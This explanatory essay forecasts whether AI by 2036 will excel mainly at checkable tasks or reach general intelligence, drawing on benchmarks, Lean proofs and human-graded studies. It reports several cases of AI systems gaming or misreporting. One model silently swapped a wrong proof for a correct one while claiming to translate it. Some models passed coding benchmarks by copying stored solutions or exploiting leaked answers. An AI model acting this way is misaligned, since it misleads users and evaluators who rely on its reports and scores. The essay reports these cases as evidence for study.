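# Predicting AI Progress Ten Years Ahead: Well-Defined Problems or General Intelligence

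## The question and the terms it depends on

Forecasters mostly agree that artificial intelligence (AI) will improve by the mid-2030s, but they disagree about which tasks it will improve at. One view is that the next ten years will bring ever stronger systems for tasks that someone can state exactly and check afterwards, such as proving theorems and writing software, while people continue to do most other work. The other view is that by about 2036 some system will have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to learn and perform nearly the whole range of human intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. It is hard to tell in advance which view is right, because a generally intelligent machine would also prove theorems and write software, so success at those tasks is consistent with both.

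### Well-specified and ill-specified tasks

Suppose a mathematician gives someone the exact statement of a theorem and asks for a proof. The rules of logic and the statement are fixed, and a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, can confirm that each line follows from the lines before it. Now suppose the owner of a small kitchenware company asks someone to take over its range of pans and make it do well. That person has to find out what "well" means to the owner, choose which pans to drop, and guess what rivals will do. Sales figures arrive months later and also depend on the season, the economy and luck. Even then, two sensible people can disagree about whether the decisions were good.

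Proving the theorem is a well-specified task. Its goal, inputs and test of success are fixed before work begins, so a person or a program can score an attempt without further judgment. Running the range of pans is ill-specified because part of the work is finding out what the owner wants, and success is a matter of judgment or appears only later. One example of such work going wrong is an AI-run shop in San Francisco, which lost $62,000 in its first four months after falling behind on the rent and approving staff leave too readily, as the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). New shops run by people lose money too, so the loss proves little, but the mistakes are more informative because neither decision was technically hard.

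Most tasks are well-specified in some ways but not in others. They differ in how clear the goal is, how soon feedback comes, whether a machine can check the result, and how stable the surroundings are. Chess is well-specified in all four ways. Share trading has a clear goal and feedback within seconds, but the market shifts as traders adapt to one another. Clinical trials are a definite test of a new drug, but they take years. Translating a program into another programming language has a clear goal, and if the original programmers wrote good tests, the result can be checked automatically, though the tests will miss whatever nobody thought to test.

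A single project can also contain both kinds of work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a famously hard literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941, into a website. His own checks and other AI systems found no major factual errors. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he complained, but it had not identified any of them on its own, and he could not always tell whether to blame its taste or his own instructions. That doubt is typical of ill-specified work, because a poor result may be the fault of the request.

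### How developers train and test AI systems

A language model is a program that predicts text, though many models now handle images and sound as well. It is built on a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by having the network predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing and correcting it when the prediction is off. This stage is called pretraining. The numbers normally stay fixed once training ends, so a model in use can read new material but does not retain it permanently.

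In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a unit test (a short program that confirms that a piece of software gives the right output), researchers call it a verifiable reward.

An agent is a model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, receives the result, and chooses again until the job is finished. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test, and the same model can score quite differently in two harnesses. Small error rates matter more as the number of steps grows. If an agent gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will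 finish a twenty-step job about 12 per cent of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99 per cent a step raises that figure to about 82 per cent.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Benchmarks lean towards well-specified tasks because these are easier to score, so a rising score is direct evidence about such tasks and only indirect evidence about others. Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those met in training. A developer can raise a benchmark score without improving generalisation by training a model on very similar questions. Rewording the benchmark's questions is one way to check whether this has happened.

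### What counts as general intelligence

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a little-noticed article on military automation. According to Huxiu, researchers looking for a book title reinvented it a few years later at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. People have never agreed on what it means. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the research association AGI Society, points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

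Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered a formal definition of intelligence in 2007: an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Their measure is a weighted sum,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and V is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. No procedure can compute K in general, which means that nobody can work out an exact score for a real system, and the formula sets no pass mark. Its contribution is the emphasis on breadth. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and two colleagues hold current AI to that older standard. In February 2026 Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been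 greatly exaggerated*, argued that people who say AGI is already here have quietly swapped breadth and flexibility for success on benchmarks. François Chollet's definition, which turns on how efficiently a system learns new skills, keeps the older emphasis.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more usable definition, based on psychology. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make that measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, weighted them equally, and tested two OpenAI models.

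| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total, out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

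The zeros for storing memories matter more than the totals, because neither model could retain what it encountered from one session to the next. Developers get round this by feeding in long documents every time, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this hides the weakness and fails on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. They also concede that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory would be badly impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the averaging itself, because it lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. GPT-5 would get zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root.

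These scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would presumably do better on vision and sound, but GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so later progress in that subject can't raise the score. Better memory would. One of the paper's co-authors expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but for continual learning, Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, thought it would take a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. The gap had not closed by April 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems in an interview described in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

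Economic definitions of general intelligence are based on what a system can do for an employer. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Caporal quotes in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, uses the definition "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, this includes physical work, which the ten-ability profile leaves out. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered a cruder definition, an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

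The choice of definition can change whether a model counts as generally intelligent, as it does for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released a few months before GPT-5. For decades many people took Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation, as a strong sign of general intelligence. In a 2025 experiment, people who talked for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and with another person picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* GPT-4.5 therefore passed by Turing's standard but failed by the ability profile, on which even its stronger successor, GPT-5, reached only 57 per cent.

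Whether newer systems count as AGI also depends on the definition. Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and he judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. He thought it probably does not qualify if AGI means consistently running a business without help, but he stopped his own trial after the planning stage, so that conclusion is based on his judgment. A predicted date for AGI therefore means little without a definition, and surveys of forecasters use several.

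### Three outcomes for 2036

One possible outcome is that AI in 2036 consists of very strong tools limited to work that a program can check. These systems outdo every human at proofs and code, while people still decide what to ask for, notice when they have asked for the wrong thing, and judge the results that no program can score. Another is gradual broadening, in which AI learns to do marketing, teaching, legal advice and laboratory work one at a time, each after developers have gathered data and built ways of grading it, and no single year stands out. The third is general intelligence, in which a system learns an unfamiliar job much as a capable new employee would, from instructions, examples and its own mistakes. Gradual broadening and general intelligence could produce the same list of jobs that AI can do, but they differ in how much effort it takes to add another job to the list.

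Even the narrowest of these outcomes could change a great deal, so how general AI becomes is a separate question from how much it matters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that better chips and algorithms could cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, even if the best systems became no more capable. The paper cautions that the fall may be smaller, for instance if useful work comes to require much larger models.

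In his 2025 case for AGI by 2030, Benjamin Todd argued that computing power and research effort could keep growing at their recent pace until around 2030 but not much longer, because money, electricity and other inputs would run short. Either AI becomes good enough before then to speed up AI research, or progress probably slows. He also gave the best argument he knew against his own position. AI may become superhuman at clearly defined, discrete tasks but remain poor at ill-defined work that takes a long time and depends on a lot of context, because such work offers no quick check to train against and is rare in the training data. If professional jobs consist largely of such work, AI stays a tool. For example, a programmer who spends half the week writing code, and starts writing it ten times faster, gets less than twice as much done overall.

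Todd answered that AI systems were completing steadily longer tasks, and that people can usually break a long task into short ones. The weak point in this argument is the need to break up the task. Dividing a project into clear pieces is easy to automate when the project is clear from the start, but for the range of pans, dividing it is most of the job. Todd also allowed for mixed results and called the evidence inconclusive.

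By the end of 2026, the most capable systems had made great progress on well-specified work. Genewein and colleagues' examples include a proof, put forward by OpenAI, about when the equations of fluid flow break down under an external force, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. Reports conflict on the most famous claim, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that an Anthropic researcher announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it, whereas Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* calls it unsolved and credits Claude with improving a related bound from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On less well-specified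 work, the systems are useful but uneven. When asked to find and answer an open question in entrepreneurship research, Fable 5.2 wrote a paper estimating that Colorado's cut in its company filing fee from $50 to $1 had raised registrations by about 17 per cent, without a matching rise in later business activity. Mollick thought the paper better at first reading than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but it was 182 pages long because the model had added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

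## Why AI improves fastest on tasks with checkable answers

Part of this unevenness comes from how developers train the systems. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. A developer with a proof checker or unit tests can score millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them, but scoring a marketing plan takes an experienced reader or a year of sales figures.

### Training with verifiable rewards

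For example, a developer might give a model a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes several solutions, say eight, which differ because it picks each fragment of text partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and adjusts the network to make solutions above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

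Suppose two of the eight solutions are right. The average score is 2/8, or 0.25, so each right solution gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. These numbers set the direction and strength of each adjustment. If six of the eight were right, each right solution would get only +0.25, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

If all eight attempts fail, each one scores the average of 0, so the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed, because each one again scores the average. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92 per cent of the time. Making 64 attempts lowers the chance that all of them fail to about 53 per cent, but takes eight times as much computation. Developers therefore need problems that the current model sometimes gets right, and harder ones as it improves.

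A checker alone does not produce progress. The blogger Zvi recalls in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people used to gloat about how bad language models were at mathematics. Proof checkers already existed then, but a model that almost never succeeds gives the training procedure almost nothing to reinforce.

The procedure also rewards each attempt as a whole. A correct answer reached by bad reasoning gets the same +0.75 as one reached by sound reasoning, and a good argument with a slip on the last line gets −0.25. This matters less over many problems, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than luck does. But the training reinforces only what passes the check, whether or not it is what the developer wanted. TechSpot notes that the method is harder to apply where correctness is less clear, as in creative work and ethical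 questions, although developers can have another model mark answers against written criteria.

### Wei's argument

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this observation into a prediction in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A hard Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can confirm a finished grid. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

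Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He gives five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
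- The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

Most benchmarks fail the last condition because they only mark each answer right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging over many examples gives a finer score. The kitchenware company's range of pans meets almost none of the conditions.

A task's place on this scale can change. A competition problem becomes trivial to check once someone supplies an answer key, as does a coding problem once someone writes thorough tests. But an answer key exists only for problems someone has already solved. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, separates such problems from ones that a program can check without a key, such as a coding task that comes with its own tests. Developers can train a model on problems with a key, but they then depend on its skill carrying over to problems without one. When no key is needed, a system can also guess and check on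 the very problem people want solved. Google's AlphaEvolve works this way on questions such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. The method that finds the answer need not be useful for anything else, since people needed only that answer.

Wei's main historical evidence is weaker than it looks. He observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of them are easy to check. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it failed the first four conditions. The record therefore consists almost entirely of checkable tasks and can't show that AI improved more slowly on others. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can excuse any checkable task that AI keeps failing by calling it unsolvable. The mechanism supports Wei better, since quick and reliable scores let developers make many accurate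 adjustments to a model.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

The claim that AI masters checkable tasks first is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that progress largely stops there, so that AI in 2036 would still be poor at work that no program can score. Only the stronger claim implies that AI will remain a specialised tool.

Wei holds the weak thesis. He expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks, but he does not say that AI will stop improving at other tasks. Benjamin Todd's argument against his own forecast comes closer to the strong thesis, but he did not hold that thesis.

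The programmer Taylor Gordon Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, expects large language models to plateau. He predicted that at the end of 2027 they would still be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs, "except by accident", though they would stay on task for longer, especially on simple, well-specified work. But he draws the line between "shallow" thinking, which is recall and step-by-step processing, and "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind finds a useful new connection. He argues that current models are badly built for deep thinking because they cannot revise a choice within a single pass through the network and discard most of their intermediate work after each fragment of text. He thinks writing out the reasoning helps only a little. He describes these views as intuition from his own programming and admits that he can't prove them.

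The difference matters when judging new results. An AI proof of a famous conjecture fits the strong thesis, because proofs can be checked. It is harder to reconcile with Lunt's view, because solving a hard open problem seems to require the thinking he says the models lack.

The forecast then depends on how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao, discussing how to train AI on proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, said, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." The next month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems. Three former Olympiad winners graded its proofs, which it wrote in ordinary language. OpenAI said that it had not trained the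 model specifically for the contest. If so, skill had carried over to answers that no program was scoring. That counts somewhat against the strong thesis, though Olympiad proof problems still closely resemble problems that come with answer keys.

### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics has the strictest automatic checks of any field, so if Wei is right, progress there should be unusually fast, and it has been. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a benchmark of 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 per cent. The software company Vellum reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gave a score of 97.6 per cent.

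The last figure, 97.6 per cent, comes from a revised set of problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven. That left 43, two of them public, so the score matches 40 correct answers out of the other 41. Some earlier models may have lost points for correct answers, and part of the rise from 38 per cent probably reflects the repairs. Even so, a near-perfect score on the repaired set is a very large change in fourteen months.

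OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, but the evidence does not suggest that it trained on them. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the ones Epoch had held back. The difference is not statistically significant, but training on the answers would have favoured the problems OpenAI had. Anthropic did not fund the benchmark, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 per cent on the corrected set.

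A Tier 4 problem is easy to mark because somebody already knows the answer. The model submits a short program that returns a number or formula, and how it reached that answer doesn't affect the score. Research usually requires a proof of something that nobody has proved, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to judge without expert review.

### How proof checkers make open problems checkable

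A proof assistant such as Lean removes much of that difficulty. Someone writes the conjecture in Lean's language, the model writes a proof or disproof in the same language, and Lean checks it. The proof may not use a keyword that tells Lean to skip a gap. Nobody has to know in advance whether the conjecture is true, so an unsolved problem can provide a training signal just as a school exercise can.

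*FrontierMath Erdős* uses this method to compare models on equal terms. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 significant and difficult problems from the 652 posed by Paul Erdős that were still open. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 per cent, and four other models solved none.

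Epoch then ran more attempts with larger budgets and different harnesses. Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. It succeeded in all six attempts at one problem and all four at another, but in only one of three attempts at two others. The repeated successes are hard to call accidents in Lunt's sense, although one was a counterexample, which a long mechanical search might also find. Another 172 attempts, spread over most of the remaining problems, produced no solutions.

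The same model thus scored 97.6 per cent on one set of machine-checked problems and 3 per cent on another. Developers can train a model on a task because its answers can be checked, but they cannot tell from this how soon the model will master it. The low score is also partly due to the fact that a proof that cites a known theorem in one line may need the whole theorem written out in Lean if nobody has done that before. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

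However, the cost of writing proofs in Lean is falling. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the proof and 17 to write and verify it in Lean. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimated that the cost had fallen by four orders of magnitude. He expects the same method to work for security policies, financial contracts and critical software, which he considers easier to formalise than research mathematics. If he is right, checkable work will extend well beyond mathematics.

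Lean checks only the proof written in its code, which may differ from the argument a user asked an AI to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, together with a wrong proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate this proof into Lean, Astra wrote a correct one instead without saying so, and Lean accepted it. The user therefore could not tell from the result whether the original argument was correct. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work, where one estimate in the paper is stronger than the version in the Lean code. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach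 to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

OpenAI left much more unchecked in its largest release, published on 6 October 2026, which contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, this suggests a success rate of about 9 per cent. Most results took about three hours of computing each at the level of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service.

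OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected the two others. The company also revised 14 more. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the release to prove right or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean versions. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, because without them outsiders can't tell which kinds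 of problem are hard for the model.

Three weeks later OpenAI claimed three more results. One would overturn the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain problems. OpenAI published that proof with Lean code, and Inc. Russia reports that the specialists checking it include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. Another result concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists considered it, so outsiders had little to judge it by.

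### Does "well-specified" still exclude anything?

These results support the weak thesis, but they also suggest that the term "well-specified" may be too broad. A conjecture that experts have failed to resolve for decades meets the definition once someone states it in Lean, even though it is nothing like a routine exercise. If developers later find reliable ways to score legal advice or lesson plans, a defender of the strong thesis could call those tasks well-specified too. The claim that AI succeeds only on such tasks would then rule out almost nothing.

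The claim stays testable if forecasters classify each task before AI attempts it, using the checks that exist at the time, and treat building a new check as part of the work. By that rule, proving a stated conjecture is well-specified, but choosing one worth proving and explaining the proof so that other people can use it are not. Mathematics had a head start because mathematicians already agreed on what counts as a proof. Epoch AI had an AI system write 18 of the Erdős problems in Lean and found the statements fairly simple. Nobody could write a formal statement of the range of pans problem without first settling what the owner wants.

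The October manuscripts give some idea of how one model does on the parts of mathematics that no program scores. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder about the ones he looked at, which he thought cited other authors better. The proofs were mostly promising and the writing was erratic, which fits the weak thesis, though this evidence rests on a few readers' impressions.

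Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the problems, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not answer a question from *Scientific American* about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model was already doing some of the ill-specified work of choosing questions, and the next thing to find out is whether mathematicians consider those questions worth asking.

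### When the check is faulty

Software tests are much less strict than proof checkers, and the programmer Keles doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of AI programming, shows how this can affect a score.

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real repair to a public software project. The model sees a description of the bug and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that one of the company's older models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks, even though three experts had approved every task when OpenAI assembled the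 set in 2024.

Many of the tests were too strict. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. Other tests checked repairs that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests also checked repairs to two others. About 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, were faulty, so a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

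OpenAI also found leaked answers. The repairs were public, and developers train models on public code. Given only one task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task's description and the exact repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it used the project's release notes to fill in a detail that the task had left out. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, we can't judge how good a model is from its score alone.

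OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, later in 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable as written. By OpenAI's estimate, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70 per cent. The best models scored ten points more, so they must have passed some broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs. Some models also passed tasks by copying solutions from the projects' stored histories, which led the testing firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent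 of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Similar faults do more damage in training, because training reinforces whatever passes. Suppose three of eight attempts repair a program correctly, but the tests require a function name that the task didn't mention, and only one attempt uses it. The average score is 0.125, so that attempt gets +0.875, while the other two correct repairs get −0.125, the same as the five wrong ones. Repeated often enough, this teaches a model to guess what the tests check for. A lax test has the opposite fault and gives full marks to a half-finished repair.

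The quality of the checks may also partly explain why AI does better on some well-specified tasks than on others. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads other models on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, where the tests are looser. This is weak evidence, since the comparison is based on one model. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new, purpose-built coding benchmarks, and in its February audit it also favoured having trained reviewers grade work as a whole. It concedes that such grading takes a lot of resources, because it requires the expert labour that automatic checks save.

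## How AI does on work without a clear measure of success

A manager who takes over the kitchenware company's pans has to find out what the owner wants and keep track of a lot of background, such as a promise to a supplier in March that rules out a discount in June. The manager should also learn from mistakes in the first year so that the second goes better. Many decisions have to be judged long before the sales figures arrive, because by then it is too late to change those decisions.

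Programs can't score most work that lacks a clear measure of success, so researchers pay experts to judge it. This is slow and expensive, which keeps the studies small, and the experts often disagree. In the most informative studies, people judge work that a program has already scored.

### Code that passes its tests

Software suits this comparison because experts already review it routinely. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits a proposed edit, and one of the project's maintainers reviews it before merging it into the main version. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the model's code passed the original developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR examined 15 of the submissions by hand and found none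 that a maintainer could have merged as it stood.

Four of those 15 had passed every test, and only one of the four had a fault in its main logic. But none included adequate tests of its own, three lacked proper documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. The model had done useful work, but METR estimated that a person would still need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had spent on the average task. Both projects have very high standards, so the shortfall may be smaller elsewhere.

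In a second study, by METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The repairs came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed human repairs that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average, and the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

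OpenAI's audit found tests that rejected correct repairs, so automatic scores can be too low as well as too high. METR does not treat its result as a fixed limit on the models. Each model had one attempt and received no comments, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about style.

### Freelance projects and office documents

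*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) extended human grading to work other than code. Its benchmark consists of real freelance projects, such as 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

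At the launch in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a July update that put Claude Fable 5 at 16.1 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives Fable 5 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier models' designs, but the setting for the stone still looked unprofessional.

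Projects that took people longer were not harder for the models. The models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that a skilled professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, also uses human graders. It covers documents, presentations and similar products from 44 occupations, and professionals compare a model's version with a human one without knowing which is which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human version on about 48 per cent of tasks, and OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 that December. The best agents were failing almost every Remote Labor Index project during the same period, so needing a human grader does not necessarily make a task hard for AI. Most GDPval tasks call for files that a model can write directly, while many of the freelance projects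 in the Remote Labor Index require it to operate design software.

Both benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work ill-specified. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, points out that the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a profession. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing directly with a client or waiting to see how something turns out. It therefore tests whether a model can do good work from a clear brief, but not whether it can work out what the brief should be.

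### Research questions with no set method

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left more for the agent to decide. They gave it the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results from 1 to 6, as they would for the conference.

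They gave a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, and their first ideas resembled the authors' early ones. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in the data and, when those failed, concluded that no method could work.

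The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and the built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. These reviews raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and they left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, they saw most of the same problems, although this agent used up its budget in just over two days.

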